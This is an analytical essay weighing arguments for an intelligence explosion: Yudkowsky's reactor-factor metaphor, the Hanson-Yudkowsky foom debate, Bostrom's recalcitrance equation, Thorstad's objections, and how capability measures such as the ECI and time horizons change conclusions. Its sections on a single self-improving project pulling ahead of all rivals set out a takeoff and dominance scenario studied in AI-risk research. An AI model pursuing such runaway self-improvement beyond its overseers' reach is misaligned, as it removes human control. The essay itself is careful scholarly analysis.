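Yudkowsky uses the multiplication factor k of a nuclear reactor as a metaphor for the return on reinvested cognitive work. In a reactor, a neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons that can split further atoms. The factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

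His example is the first reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. With a k of 1.0006, the neutron level took about 1,155 generations, or two minutes, to double. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that appear late. If the "prompt" neutrons, which appear immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

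An AI could also get some returns sooner than others. Rewriting its own software or renting more servers might take hours, but a new chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose quick returns are enough to sustain the process. A short cycle can matter more than a large gain. An investment that grows 0.1 percent an hour, with the gains reinvested, multiplies more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than one that pays back a hundredfold over the same year.

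Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would start the reaction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can make an equivalent calculation for AI. The metaphor also leaves out how k and the length of a generation might change as the AI improves, so it covers only exponential growth.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if each further gain takes exponentially more work, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding these to the original investment raises the yield to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

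If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson. An "intelligence explosion" happens if k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

Yudkowsky expects the explosion because an AI could invest in improving its own mind. Farming, science and computers all brought people large returns, but nobody could reinvest those returns in a bigger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. This is a good reason to expect an AI's returns to be higher than ours. We can't infer from it how much higher, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in earlier investments in better thinking.

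### What human evolution shows

By Yudkowsky's figures, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only another 1.8 million to get to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the later stages should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. Brain size didn't grow exponentially either, since a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

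He also argues from the brain's energy use. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so a more efficient brain could do the same thinking with less. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, evolution would have shrunk their brains to save energy. Their brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

This is fairly strong evidence against a fizzle between the level of an ape and that of a human. But years are a poor measure of how much selection took place. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors relied more on intelligence to compete, so the later stages may have required more selection in less time. Yudkowsky replies that each improvement must still have been useful enough to spread. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by 3 percent has only about a 6 percent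 chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. If the benefits of a better brain had become tiny, the mutations that improved it would mostly have disappeared.

That reply limits how far returns in offspring can have fallen. Returns in intelligence could have fallen further, because a slightly cleverer person might win a disproportionate share of mates, as Yudkowsky concedes. Some of the gains may also have been one-offs. Language let our ancestors pass on knowledge and do things that no isolated genius could, but a species crosses that threshold only once. Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. His doubt seems reasonable, but it is a guess about thresholds that nobody has yet seen.

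The biggest limitation is that this record has no feedback loop. Natural selection was as blind when it acted on *Homo erectus* as on *Australopithecus*, and our ancestors' growing intelligence did not help redesign their brains. The record can therefore suggest how difficult it is to improve a mind from outside, but estimating k also requires knowing how good a designer each level of intelligence makes, which the fossils don't show.

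Yudkowsky argues that building intelligence should at least be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, since half a wheel is useless to an animal. This supports the idea that people can build human-level AI, but it doesn't show how much further that AI could improve itself.

### Chess programs and chips

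Computer chess has improved through better programs as well as faster hardware. Exponentially more computing power for an unchanged program produces only a linear rise in its rating, which by itself looks like a fizzle. But by Yudkowsky's figures, IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. A player rated 500 points higher than an opponent can expect to win about 95 percent of the available points.

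Better software can therefore make up for a lot of hardware, and an estimate based only on hardware would miss much of the return. However, people wrote the better software. A program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs, so this record also lacks a feedback loop.

Chip design comes closer to a feedback loop because engineers use computers to design computers. Yudkowsky notes that Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the computing power of its chips grew exponentially at a faster rate. If returns had been logarithmic, exponentially growing spending would have produced only linear progress. This is evidence against the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out, though Intel also benefited from discoveries made elsewhere, and its designers' brains didn't improve along with the chips.

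Yudkowsky wanted researchers to build formal models that would fit all of these records, rather than use one record as the model for AI, since each is about a different kind of investment. He didn't give a numerical estimate of k, but he thought history ruled out most of the regular curves that would not lead to an explosion.

The evidence makes returns that are logarithmic everywhere very implausible. But much of it also fits a k slightly above 1, and the world economy, which Yudkowsky also discusses, has grown in roughly that way. His case for an explosion rather than a combustion therefore rests mainly on the argument that an AI could reinvest in its own mind.

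### Hanson's case for many small contributions

Yudkowsky had debated these questions with Hanson on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to make better tools and keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. His real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools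 never seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

Hanson argued that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A small team with a brilliant idea can't easily replace that community, and he saw no reason why a small team with an AI would do better.

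Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. In his view, this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not, because the mouse made its users' work easier but left their brains unchanged. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

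Engelbart's failure is good evidence that improving your own tools isn't enough, but his loop was also weak. If editing and sharing documents took up a fifth of the team's time, perfect tools for these tasks would have made the team only 25 percent more productive. An AI that could do all the research would have a much stronger loop. It would still need Hanson's thousands of small insights, though, so Yudkowsky's reply works only if one project's AI can produce about as many as everyone else.

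Yudkowsky thought this was possible because he considered human communities very inefficient. People have to communicate through speech and writing, spend years in school learning what others already know, and can't copy their best researchers. His example was a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. The team played far better than its best individual members could, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, and admitted that this makes the evidence much weaker.

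Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson distrusted new theoretical concepts that nobody had tested on familiar cases. In Yudkowsky's account, Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in growth, such as farming and industry, and so forecast a world economy that doubles every week to month. Yudkowsky objected that those growth rates came from human brains that stayed much the same, so they might not hold once brains improved. He also complained that everyone who extrapolates like this picks a different precedent. Ray Kurzweil, for example, chose Moore's law.

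Yudkowsky is right that a trend can break when its cause changes. But knowing that a trend will break upward doesn't tell us how far, and he conceded that his predictions were only qualitative. Hanson was still unpersuaded when he looked back on the debate in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*. He wrote that he had given foom a much lower probability than Yudkowsky, and that Bostrom's book "basically just assumes the scenario".

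### A fast explosion need not have one winner

Much of this debate was about where an explosion would happen rather than how fast it would be. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, in which a single AI and a small team start with tiny resources and pull ahead through one big software innovation. Hanson doubted this, but he also forecast an economy that would grow extremely fast by any ordinary standard, and he expected many participants to share the growth.

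Yudkowsky thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to be local if there are only a few projects, they keep their work secret, and their designs are too different to exchange improvements. It is more likely to be global if many similar AIs trade improvements, so that each gets most of its gains from the others. He compares this with the economic growth of countries. In 2013 China was growing at around 8 percent a year and Australia at 3 percent, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import our ancestors' genes, so they fell further and further behind.

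Faster growth in intelligence makes it easier for a leader to pull away. If two projects follow the same exponential path six months apart, the second has 71 percent of the leader's intelligence when intelligence doubles every year, but less than 2 percent when it doubles every month. Yudkowsky expected returns so large that one project would probably win regardless of other conditions. But he also said that open-source chess programs, which improved faster because their developers shared ideas, had made a global explosion seem more plausible to him.

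Even then, Ben Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a self-improving AI gets a lasting lead only if self-improvement is its fastest way to progress. If it could progress faster by doing paid work and buying what it needs, its growth would depend on that of the wider economy. If developers shared or licensed their algorithms, rivals could assemble an equally advanced AI whenever it was profitable.

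High returns are therefore evidence for a fast explosion, but for a single project to win, its advances must also not leak and its rivals must be unable to buy something just as good. Conversely, a project with a closely guarded secret might stay ahead for years without any explosion.

### Bostrom's equation

In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sums up the speed of progress in one formula:

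rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Doubling optimization power makes progress twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but doesn't change the speed if recalcitrance also doubles.

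Bostrom expects optimization power, the effort put into improving a system, to rise in two phases after a machine reaches human level. At first, most of the effort still comes from people, and it grows because a promising system attracts more researchers and money. Later the system may become capable enough to supply most of the effort itself, a point he calls the "crossover". From then on, any increase in its intelligence increases that effort proportionally. He concludes that a takeoff could be fast even if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stayed constant or rose a little.

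#### A thousandfold gain in 18 months

Bostrom's worked example begins before the system can contribute to its own design. He assumes that the people working on it supply a constant optimization power of 1 and that its intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. Then dI/dt = aI, where a = (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 per month. Because optimization power is 1, recalcitrance must be 1/(aI), so each further unit of intelligence takes less effort than the last.

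Now let the system work on itself as well, with an optimization power equal to its intelligence. The total is 1 + I, and dividing it by the recalcitrance gives:

dI/dt = aI(1 + I)

If I = 1 at the start, the system contributes exactly as much as the people do. The solution is:

I = e^(at) / (2 − e^(at))

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, when e^(at) reaches 4/3. It passes 1,000 less than a day before the 18-month mark, and becomes infinite at exactly 18 months, when e^(at) reaches 2. People working alone would only have doubled it in those 18 months.

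This result depends on recalcitrance falling as intelligence rises. The table changes only that assumption and keeps the initial speed the same.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Twofold | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = aI(1 + I) | 7.5 months | 16 months | 17.7 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = a(1 + I) | 11 months | 3.7 years | 8.5 years | 13 years |
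| Rises with the square root of I | dI/dt = a(1 + I)/√I | 13 months | 7.3 years | 36 years | 130 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = a(1 + I)/I | 15 months | 16 years | 206 years | 2,100 years |

In every row, intelligence initially grows by 7.7 percent a month and first doubles within 15 months. But a thousandfold gain takes 18 months in the top row and more than two millennia in the bottom one. Once I is large, the growth exponent p is close to 2 in the top row, 1 in the row with constant recalcitrance, 0.5 in the one with the square root, and 0 in the bottom row.

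The case in the bottom row could arise for a reason Hoffman suggests, which is that more intelligent systems might be more complex and so take more intelligence to understand well enough to improve. If this difficulty rises as quickly as the system's own ability, it almost completely cancels the feedback.

### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

Besides the worked example, Bostrom argues that improving a machine beyond human level might be easier than getting it there. He considers improvements to algorithms, content (what the system knows) and hardware.

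Algorithms might improve suddenly if a single missing insight had held AI back. Finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it in one step. Or a system might combine specialised techniques with a general reasoner that contributes nothing until it outperforms them. People would see no progress for a while, and then overall performance would rise as fast as the general reasoner improved. Bostrom also cites Yudkowsky's point that we exaggerate the difference between a "village idiot" and Einstein because we compare people only with each other. On a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, the two would be very close, and an AI might cross the gap quickly.

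Bostrom calls unused resources, such as content and hardware, an "overhang". In his example, a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could also buy more hardware. For a million dollars, they could expand a system that first ran on an ordinary PC a few thousand times, although expanding one that already needed a supercomputer would cost much more. Custom-made chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred.

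Bostrom makes a similar argument for brain emulation. The first emulation might require many expensive scanning machines, but improving it would mostly be a software problem. He expects recalcitrance to rise again once programmers have made the easiest improvements.

Thorstad accepts that emulations, content and hardware could all improve, but sees no reason to think the gains would be large or lasting enough to produce superintelligence. On content, he points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. He considers the missing insight and the general reasoner to be restatements of the hope for an explosion, since Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely.

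Members of an online reading group raised further problems in *Superintelligence 6*. One pointed out that the examples of the general reasoner and the village idiot show how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, but not that recalcitrance will be low. Others asked why an AI that could learn from the internet wouldn't have done so before reaching human level, or why its developers would leave cheap and useful hardware unused. Someone replied that the ability to use a resource might arrive all at once, but then admitted that this jump would need explaining too.

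The objection to overhangs has held up well. Developers trained today's language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level, so the content overhang in Bostrom's example was largely gone before any system could have exploited it in the way he describes. The objection applies less clearly to hardware, because a company can still move many of its computers from one use to another, though it can do this only once before it has to wait for new ones.

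A one-off gain could still matter a great deal. If recalcitrance is constant but only a tenth as high as in the table, a thousandfold gain takes 16 months instead of 13 years. That is slightly faster than in the top row, even though growth is only exponential. An overhang would have this effect only if it kept recalcitrance low all the way to a thousandfold gain. Bostrom gives examples of improvements that take little effort, but not enough to show that they would last that long.

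### The argument from chip progress

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is historical. In the passage Thorstad quotes, Bostrom says that a doubling of capacity every 18 months roughly matches Moore's law combined with advances in software. If people achieved this growth with constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to capacity.

Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because keeping Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research. According to Hoffman, Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the resources going into chips seem to have been growing. Thorstad also objects that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, so doubling hardware doesn't double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's model this would not produce even exponential growth.

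The objection about effort is weaker than it seems. Thorstad's figure is for the effort needed to double hardware capacity, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew by a factor of about 3 million. With 18 times the effort, engineers were then adding about 3 million times as much capacity each year, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. If we measured intelligence by hardware capacity, recalcitrance would have fallen roughly in proportion to 1/I^0.8 instead of 1/I. In Bostrom's example, intelligence would then become infinite after about 23 months instead of 18.

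The objection about intelligence is more serious. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence instead of doubling intelligence. If constant effort had produced the doublings, each unit would have taken the same effort, which corresponds to the constant-recalcitrance row of the table. Growth would still be exponential, but a thousandfold gain would take 13 years.

Together, the two corrections give Thorstad's result. If each doubling of hardware adds just one unit of intelligence, and later doublings take more effort than earlier ones, then recalcitrance rises and growth is slower than exponential. So Thorstad is right that chip progress doesn't support Bostrom's model, provided that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Someone who measured intelligence as proportional to hardware could accept the eighteen-fold increase in effort and still get an explosion,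 so the choice of measure matters more here than the historical data on research effort.

That leaves Bostrom's argument about optimization power. If an AI's contribution to research rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence will grow exponentially, perhaps fast enough to transform the world within a decade or two. This takeoff would be much slower than the one in the worked example, but it doesn't require recalcitrance to fall.

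This still doesn't establish when the feedback would begin. One member of the reading group in *Superintelligence 6* noted that the chapter gives no figure for how much optimization power would grow or where the crossover lies. Projects often attract more interest without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful ideas. This is Hanson's objection, and Bostrom's equation can't resolve it because the equation applies equally well to one project and to a whole economy. Researchers have since tried to estimate the missing quantities with formal models, partly by measuring how strongly research output responds to each of its inputs.

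### What the two accounts need

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments both require an AI that can do enough AI research to drive its own progress, but their other requirements differ. Yudkowsky thought Good's ultraintelligent machine set this threshold far too high. He guessed that it lay somewhere between an improved version of existing tools for optimising programs and a machine with von Neumann's ability that thought faster and worked on more things at once.

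For Yudkowsky's fast explosion:

- The AI gets back considerably more cognitive work than it invests.
- Most of this return comes quickly, from better software and from computers that it can rent or otherwise obtain, without waiting for new factories.
- Returns stay high until the AI is far better than people at solving problems.

For Bostrom's worked example:

- The AI's optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence, so extra intelligence is as useful for research as the same amount of human effort.
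- Recalcitrance keeps falling as intelligence rises. If it stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it rises steadily with intelligence, growth is slower than that.
- The measure of intelligence is one on which both of these are true at once.

For one project to end up far ahead of all the others, its improvements must also stay secret or be useless to its rivals, and it must progress faster alone than it could by trading with everyone else.

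## What quantity is supposed to grow

Bostrom's worked example needs a measure of intelligence that nobody has specified, and most other abstract accounts have the same problem. Chalmers's 10 percent gains and the growth exponent p have no definite meaning until someone defines a unit for intelligence, or for the capacities that Chalmers sometimes uses instead.

The choice of unit makes a large difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests of AI models into one capability score and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. It also compared this score with METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Each extra unit of capability went with a time horizon about 40 times as long. The same progress is therefore linear in the capability score and exponential in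 the time horizon, which grows about 7.6-fold a year.

Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that graphs of capability scores suggest steady improvement while graphs of time horizons suggest a rush towards the singularity, although the two are "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

### What a change of scale can alter

Similarly, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Multiples make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so measuring it requires a true zero as well as equal units, and a measure that only ranks machines has neither.

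If a scale only has to rank machines in the right order, any history in which intelligence keeps rising can be made linear. Labeling each level of intelligence with the number of years machines took to reach it makes intelligence rise by one unit a year for any such history. Replacing each label y with 2^y makes intelligence double every year over the same history.

Milder changes of scale matter less. If the new scale is a positive power of the old one, J = I^m, the growth exponent changes from p to 1 + (p − 1)/m. For example, an exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.25 if we square the old numbers and 2 if we take their square roots, both still above 1. Exponential growth (p = 1) stays exponential. Taking logarithms, however, turns exponential growth into linear growth.

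Any new scale that increases with the old one keeps levels of intelligence in the same order. It also preserves growth to infinity at a finite date, as long as the new scale has no upper limit. If machines pass every level of intelligence before year 20, they still do so when the levels are renumbered. The table shows the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, with p = 1.5, on three scales.

| Year | I | Logarithm of I | I/(1 + I) |
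|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| 19 | 400 | 5.99 | 0.998 |
| 20 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

On the logarithmic scale, growth looks modest for much longer but still becomes infinite in year 20. The last scale can't go above 1, so the same explosion looks like progress that slows down and stops.

The strict definition of an intelligence explosion, growth to infinity in finite time, therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the looser definitions do. But hardly anyone expects literally infinite growth. For a finite explosion, the claims that don't depend on the scale are about dates, because they need no unit of intelligence. One such claim is that machines will go from matching one researcher to outperforming the whole field within a year.

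### A measure with a maximum

Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 for its expected performance averaged over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, so real machines could approach its score but never reach it. Hutter observes that, at face value, this limit would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

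Hutter uses chess to show that whether intelligence explodes can depend on how it is measured. Suppose perfect play counts as 1, and at each time t before 1 the best program has intelligence I = t. On this scale, programs approach perfect play without an explosion. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity as t approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t.

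That seems right for chess, but in other settings small differences near the top can matter a lot. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability adds less than one percentage point but removes nine out of ten failures. Hutter allows that among very advanced agents, a tiny lead on his measure might decide which one survives. A measure with a maximum can't grow to infinity, but that isn't evidence that machines' effects will stop growing.

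### Test scores and task lengths

Test scores are the easiest measure to obtain, but their units depend on which questions the test's designers chose. The FrontierMath benchmark, for example, has 300 difficult mathematics problems. A model whose score rises from 30 to 50 percent has solved 60 more, but those 60 might all have required the same skill that the model previously lacked, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out. Scores also cannot exceed 100 percent, even if there is more to learn.

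Changing the scale doesn't change which of two models ranks higher, but the ranking can be unclear until people agree on what they are ranking. One model might solve 40 percent of the easier math problems and 20 percent of the hardest, while another solves 60 percent and 5 percent. Which one is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, so one can meaningfully be called twice as long as another, but that doesn't mean the model is twice as capable. In Lewis's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take people 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, completes half of those that take 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

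Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them, so a steady improvement in ability unlocks exponentially longer tasks. Lewis also accepts that one could treat time as the real unit and say that ability is growing exponentially. For an employer who wants to hand over work, ten hours of it may well be worth about twice as much as five. That is a reason for the employer to use time horizons, but it doesn't make them a measure of intelligence.

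### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It tries to put all models on one scale even if they took different tests. The method uses this equation:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models of similar capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

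Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. On any one benchmark, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI.

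The equation fits equally well if someone adds the same number to every capability and difficulty, or stretches the whole scale and adjusts the slopes to match. Epoch AI therefore sets two scores by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

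Differences between scores on Epoch AI's index are supposed to mean more than the scores themselves. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and a steeper trend indicates faster progress. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

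Lewis objects that the equal intervals come from the equation, not from the models. The method assumes that the benchmarks all have the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Another curve would give different intervals. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it fits the scores about as well. Lewis admits that using a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same.

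A bigger worry is that the tests change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed from April 2024. Around that time, developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, and designers produced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which tend to have steeper slopes. Lewis suspects that the index may have shifted partly towards what the new models were good at, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

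The ranking of models is more reliable than the distances between them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the correlation between the two indices is 0.95 for scores and 0.97 for rankings.

### Thirty-three million times more intelligent

Computing power has clear units, and it has grown exponentially for decades. Thorstad asks what follows if we treat it as a measure of intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so on that measure computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He finds this implausible. Anyone who accepts it, he argues, must say what kind of intelligence has grown so much, and why more of it should proportionally increase the ability to design intelligent systems.

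This is a good challenge to anyone who infers an intelligence explosion from hardware growth. But the figure sounds absurd partly because it is a multiple. A 33-million-fold increase is also 25 doublings, and the claim that computers have improved by 25 steps would not sound absurd.

Thorstad supports his view with a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, it rises with the logarithm of computing power, so exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow as an exponential of an exponential.

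For chess and Go, this result depends on the rating scale. The Elo system, which rates players by their results, is logarithmic, so a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Lewis describes an equivalent measure, Bradley-Terry strength, on which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo points, ten doublings add 600 points, which is linear progress, but they multiply the program's Bradley-Terry strength by about 32, which is exponential progress.

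Part of Thorstad's conclusion still holds on this scale. Strength has grown much more slowly than computing power, which grew about a thousandfold in the example. To keep pace, the program would have to gain about 120 Elo points each time computing power doubled. Winning odds are also a questionable measure of intelligence. The best chess programs never lose to a person, and Lewis doubts that this makes them infinitely better at chess.

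Thorstad asked his opponents for measures that rise exponentially and wrote that nobody had produced a plausible one. The following year, METR published its time horizons, which meet the request as he worded it. But if Lewis is right about how people work, the time horizons may really measure another logarithmic ability.

The evidence from the five fields shows that further gains took ever larger amounts of computing power. How this affects an explosion depends on how much each gain adds to research productivity. Suppose every doubling of computing power raises a test score by one point, so that ten doublings raise it by ten points. If each point makes research 20 percent more productive than it was before that point, the ten points make it about six times as productive. If each point adds only 20 percent of the original productivity, they make it three times as productive, even though the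 test scores are the same in both cases.

### Research output and the feedback loop

Research output is closer than any of these measures to what an explosion requires, because intelligence feeds back into its own growth through the research it produces. One way to measure the results of AI research is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the training computation, efficiency has doubled, regardless of the scale used to score performance. The gain can still differ between small and large models, and it is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no gain to fiftyfold.

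Cunningham and colleagues use a capability score to link the two halves of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models do more research. They set capability equal to e^ECI, and on this scale a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. If they had used the square root of e^ECI, the same gain would raise capability by only about 3.2 percent, but each 1 percent rise in capability would add about twice as much research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of these two effects, so it is the same on either scale.

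Whether capability accelerates therefore depends on how we measure it, but the choice of measure doesn't affect whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates. For example, if efficiency grew at a constant percentage rate, the ECI would rise in a straight line while e^ECI would grow exponentially.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Using a single capability score also means assuming that the skills that improve AI are the same ones that matter elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities need to be part of the feedback loop, so they could explode while broad ones grew slowly.

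Broad capabilities would accelerate too if each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency always improved them by the same percentage. They might not if this effect weakened as algorithms got better. The paper calls the rate at which the effect changes a "superelasticity", and it can cancel the acceleration.

For example, suppose feedback raises the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 23 percent each time efficiency doubles, which takes efficiency to infinity at a finite date. Suppose also that a 1 percent gain in efficiency initially raises broad capability by 0.5 percent, but that this effect shrinks by 29 percent with every doubling of efficiency. The growth rate of broad capability therefore falls by 13 percent each time efficiency doubles. By the time efficiency becomes infinite, broad capability has grown only 2.7-fold.

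Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. Computers already outdo people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and AI may improve fastest where answers are easy to check, as in software and mathematics. Messier practical work may require data that is harder to get. A narrow explosion could still spread, for instance if it produced algorithms that let models learn new skills from very few examples.

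The paper suggests measuring broad capabilities by their economic value. This provides a unit, but a poor one for comparing minds, because the same machine can be worth more or less as prices change. The ECI measures broad capabilities less directly. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a rapid rise in the index could reflect faster progress at easily checked tasks without much change in the rest of the economy.

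## Harder discoveries, bottlenecks and ceilings

Whichever quantity is supposed to grow, its growth can fail because each discovery takes more work than the last, one slow step holds up the rest, or little remains to be found. Thorstad's general case rests on these grounds and applies to every abstract account.

### Harder discoveries

Thorstad compares the growing difficulty of research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The shallow, easily fooled fish go first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to weeks as only deeper, shrewder ones remain. By his figures, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while growth in crop yields dropped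 by 15 percent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known measurement of research productivity, which it defines as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. To compare research effort across decades, it estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end this took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell about eighteen-fold, halving about every ten years.

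Constant percentage growth is a sensible benchmark for an intelligence explosion, because the growth exponent p also describes what happens to percentage growth, although Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why it should be the benchmark. But the eighteen-fold fall is less severe than it sounds, because it was spread over about 21 doublings of chip density, each of which took only about 14 percent more work than the one before. In Yudkowsky's series, in which researchers think twice as fast after every doubling, this extra work would delay the point where growth becomes infinite from four years to 4.7.

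AI could also supply the extra work. Suppose AI gets harder to improve at the same rate as chips, and the first doubling takes two years. If research effort stays constant, ten doublings take 39 years. If each doubling makes AI researchers productive enough to raise total effort by 14 percent, the pace holds steady and ten doublings take 20 years. If each raises total effort by 50 percent, they take eight. Progress speeds up if effort grows faster than difficulty, but Bloom and colleagues measured only the difficulty.

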